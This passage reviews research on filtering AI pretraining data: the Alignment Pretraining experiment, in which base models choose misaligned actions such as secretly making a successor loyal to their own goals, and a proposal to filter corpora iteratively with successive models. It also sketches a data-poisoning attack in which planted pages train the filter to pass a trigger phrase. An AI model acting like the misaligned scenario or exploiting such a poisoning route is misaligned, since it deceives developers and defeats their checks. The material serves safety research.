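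Tice, Radmard and colleagues tested this idea in *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), first released in December 2025. They used the unfiltered *Deep Ignorance* model as a baseline and trained another model on text with most discussion of AI removed. Their blocklist covered AI in general and hostile non-human characters such as HAL 9000, and it flagged 9.3% of pretraining documents. They trained two more models on unfiltered text plus model-written documents about AI systems behaving badly or well. These added documents made up about 1% of the tokens.

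The team then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, an AI system designing its successor can give it the developer's goals or secretly make it loyal to the system's own goals. The table shows how often each base model chose the misaligned action, meaning the one that goes against what its developers intend.

| Training text | Scenarios drawn from articles | Scenarios drawn from a textbook |
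|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Documents about AI behaving badly added | 51% | 40% |
| Documents about AI behaving well added | 9% | 6% |

Filtering helped, but adding good examples helped far more. The added documents described situations like those in the article scenarios, so the large improvement on those scenarios is unsurprising. None were written for the textbook scenarios, yet the improvement on them was about as large. Tice and colleagues point out that the good examples often show an AI system considering the harmful action and rejecting it. The filtered model had seen few such decisions of any kind.

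Choosing at random would give 50%, so the unfiltered model's 45% may partly reflect random answering rather than a settled tendency. The scenarios also measure which of two written options a model picks, not what it does when it can act. Each condition had only one training run.

The effect of the good examples persisted after the models learned to follow instructions. When a prompt also told them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model with good examples. The model trained on bad examples also did better than the unfiltered one at this stage, which resembles the earlier finding that toxic training text can make toxicity easier to remove later. Adding good examples lowered the average score on seven benchmarks by 2 to 4 percentage points.

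Filtering seems to work better on broad areas of knowledge than on narrower behaviours, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. O'Brien and colleagues suggest this is because a precise scientific fact comes from a small set of documents, and a model that never sees them can't easily work out the fact. They suggest that a tendency to insult people or comply with harmful requests doesn't depend on such facts, and that a model may need examples of bad behaviour to learn what to avoid.

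### The proposal to filter again

All these experiments filter the data once. *If It's Nice, Do It Twice* (Young, 2026) proposes using each new model to filter the training text for its successor. Meta reportedly did something similar when it used Llama 2 to filter training data for Llama 3, but Young found no systematic study of repeated filtering.

The process starts with a corpus C₀, a written constitution that states which content is acceptable, and a threshold. In round n, the developer

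- trains a model Mₙ on the corpus Cₙ
- has Mₙ score every document in Cₙ for how badly it violates the constitution
- keeps the documents that score below the threshold as Cₙ₊₁

The first model would remove obvious abuse and instructions for violence. Young hopes that the next model, trained on the cleaner text, would recognise subtler cases.

Each round can only remove documents, and the corpus is finite, so the removals must eventually stop. The corpus is then a fixed point, meaning that filtering it with the model trained on it removes nothing. The convergence proof shows only that the process reaches such a point. It gives no useful limit on the number of rounds, because in the worst case each round removes only one document.

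The proof also holds if the models judge text incorrectly. If the first model rejects nothing, the raw crawl is already a fixed point. If a later model rejects everything, the process ends with an empty corpus, which is a fixed point because it contains nothing to reject. The proof does assume that training is repeatable, but a second model trained on the final corpus with a different random seed might reject part of it.

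Young calls the result the largest self-consistent corpus that the process can reach. The process never rechecks a document after removing it, so there may be a larger corpus that would also pass the final model's filter.

A separate result concerns how fast harmful text disappears. If every round removes a fraction p of the harmful documents that remain, the share left after n rounds is

(1 − p)ⁿ

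This formula does not require the models to improve, but it assumes that they catch the same share of the remaining hazardous text in each round, even as that text gets harder to find. Young acknowledges that this share will probably fall. If the first round catches 80% and the second catches half of the rest, the two together still catch 90%.

Young also offers a limit on how much useful text the filter can cost:

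K ≥ 1 − S · |B| / |U|

K is the share of useful documents kept, S is the share of harmful documents removed, |U| is the number of useful documents, and |B| is the number that are both useful and harmful. The limit fails if the filter makes mistakes. Suppose a corpus has 1,000 harmful and 10,000 useful documents, with 100 counted in both groups. A filter removes the 900 documents that are harmful but not useful, and mistakenly removes 500 that are useful and harmless. By the formula, at least 99.1% of the useful documents should remain, but only 95% do.

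### What related experiments suggest

Young reports no experiment and asks researchers with enough compute to run one. *Building Safer AI from the Ground Up* (Clarke, 2024), an earlier proposal, is also untested. Clarke would have an existing model remove bad passages and revise doubtful ones. As with other rewriting methods, the revisions could pass on that model's own errors and habits. He estimates that running a model over the data would take about 4.3% of the compute needed to train a model like GPT-3. Young's method needs a newly trained model for each round, so it would take far more compute unless developers used models they were going to build anyway.

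The closest experiment, in *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings*, used image–caption pairs. A CLIP model trained for a while, selected the 30% or 40% of pairs that matched best, and continued training with those pairs at double weight. Repeating this several times produced a better model than training on all pairs equally. But the method targeted mismatched captions, not harmful content. It also kept the whole dataset in training and rescored all of it each round, so a pair passed over in one round could be selected in the next. Its developers did this because models that learn only from their own selections can drift towards easy examples.

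Young's proposal also depends on whether a model can recognise harmful text after training without it. Young expects that it can, because such text will be unusual compared with the clean documents the model was trained on. Rathi and Radford's results partly support this. Classifiers built on their filtered models and trained with labelled examples separated medical from other text almost as well as those built on unfiltered models, and the gap closed as the models grew. But the classifiers built on filtered models did poorly at distinguishing neurology from infectious disease. A filtered model might therefore recognise biology in general but fail to separate vaccine research from instructions for making a pathogen more dangerous.

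Much of the text Young wants to remove first is racist rhetoric, gore and conspiracy theories. The proposal cites the experiments on weapons knowledge as evidence that filtering works, but those results may not carry over to text that mainly affects how a model behaves.

### When every model misses the same documents

Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 harmful documents and the first filter catches 90% of them, leaving 100. If later models make independent mistakes and each round catches 90% of what remains, the second round leaves about 10 documents and the third leaves about 1. But if 80 of the documents look harmless to every model in the series, those 80 will remain after every round, even if each later round catches 90% of the others.

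| Harmful documents left | At the start | After round 1 | After round 2 | After round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistakes are independent | 1,000 | 100 | 10 | 1 |
| 80 look harmless to every model | 1,000 | 100 | 82 | 80 |

The two cases are identical after the first round, so a developer cannot determine which one applies by measuring the first filter's accuracy. In the second case, the next round removes 18 documents instead of 90, and the round after that removes about two. A developer who sees so few removals could conclude that the corpus is nearly clean.

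The models in the series are likely to share mistakes, because they would apply the same constitution, learn from mostly the same text, and probably have similar designs. A false medical claim in good prose could pass every round for the same reason it passed the first. To find the 80 documents, a developer would need a check that makes different mistakes, such as a model from another family or a subject specialist. Even a few missed documents could matter. Rathi and Radford warn that very large models might learn dangerous skills from the small amount of text that filters miss.

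A compromised first filter is a more serious version of the same problem. The first model trains on the raw crawl, including anything an attacker has planted there. If the planted pages train it to score every document with a certain phrase as harmless, it would keep those pages, and its successor would learn the same exemption from them. The final corpus could still contain them all, so a harmless score from the final model would not be evidence that a document is safe. Nobody appears to have tested such an attack, and it may need more documents than the simple backdoors described earlier. Starting with a filter trained on separate, trusted data would make the attack harder.

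### Good text that repeated filtering removes

Wrongly removed text adds up over repeated filtering. If each round discards 2% of ordinary good documents, about 90% remain after five rounds. If the filter discards 10% of the documents in some dialect each time, only 59% of those remain. The losses could also speed up, because each new model trains on less of the dialect and may be less familiar with it. Young relies on unfamiliarity to expose harmful text, and the same signal would then count against harmless minority writing.

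Young suggests a gentler version that changes how often documents appear instead of deleting them. The model compares documents in pairs, and the developer multiplies each document's weight by the share of comparisons it wins. Over repeated rounds, this can still nearly eliminate some documents. If one document wins half as often as another in every round, its weight relative to the other falls to less than a thousandth of its starting value after ten rounds. Scoring the full original corpus again each time, as in the CLIP experiment, would let a later model restore documents that an earlier one wrongly removed.

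### Whether people can audit the result

Young's main reply to such worries is that people can currently read the final corpus more easily than a model's internal workings. Reviewers could take a random sample and use standard statistics to estimate how much harmful text is left.

Reviewing a random sample works well for common problems but can miss rare ones. If reviewers read 10,000 random documents and find nothing harmful, they can be 95% confident that the true share is below about 0.03%. At that rate, a collection the size of Dolma 3's web data, which has 3.15 billion documents, could still contain nearly a million harmful ones. Souly and colleagues needed only 250 to create a backdoor. In the example above, if the 80 remaining documents were in a corpus of one million, a sample of 10,000 would miss all of them 45% of the time. Reviewers who drew one might also judge it harmless, as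 the models had.

Reviewers could find more by choosing which documents to read. Each round produces a score for every document, and Young suggests looking at those that successive models score differently. This could reveal a model that has begun to interpret the constitution differently, or good text that the filter has started to remove. It would not reveal documents that every model accepts.

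Some dangers also arise only when documents are combined. Young gives the example of a chemistry textbook, an equipment catalogue and a guide to logistics. A reviewer would approve each one, but together they could help someone make a weapon. Repeated filtering may leave a larger share of such material, because it removes the openly dangerous pages first.
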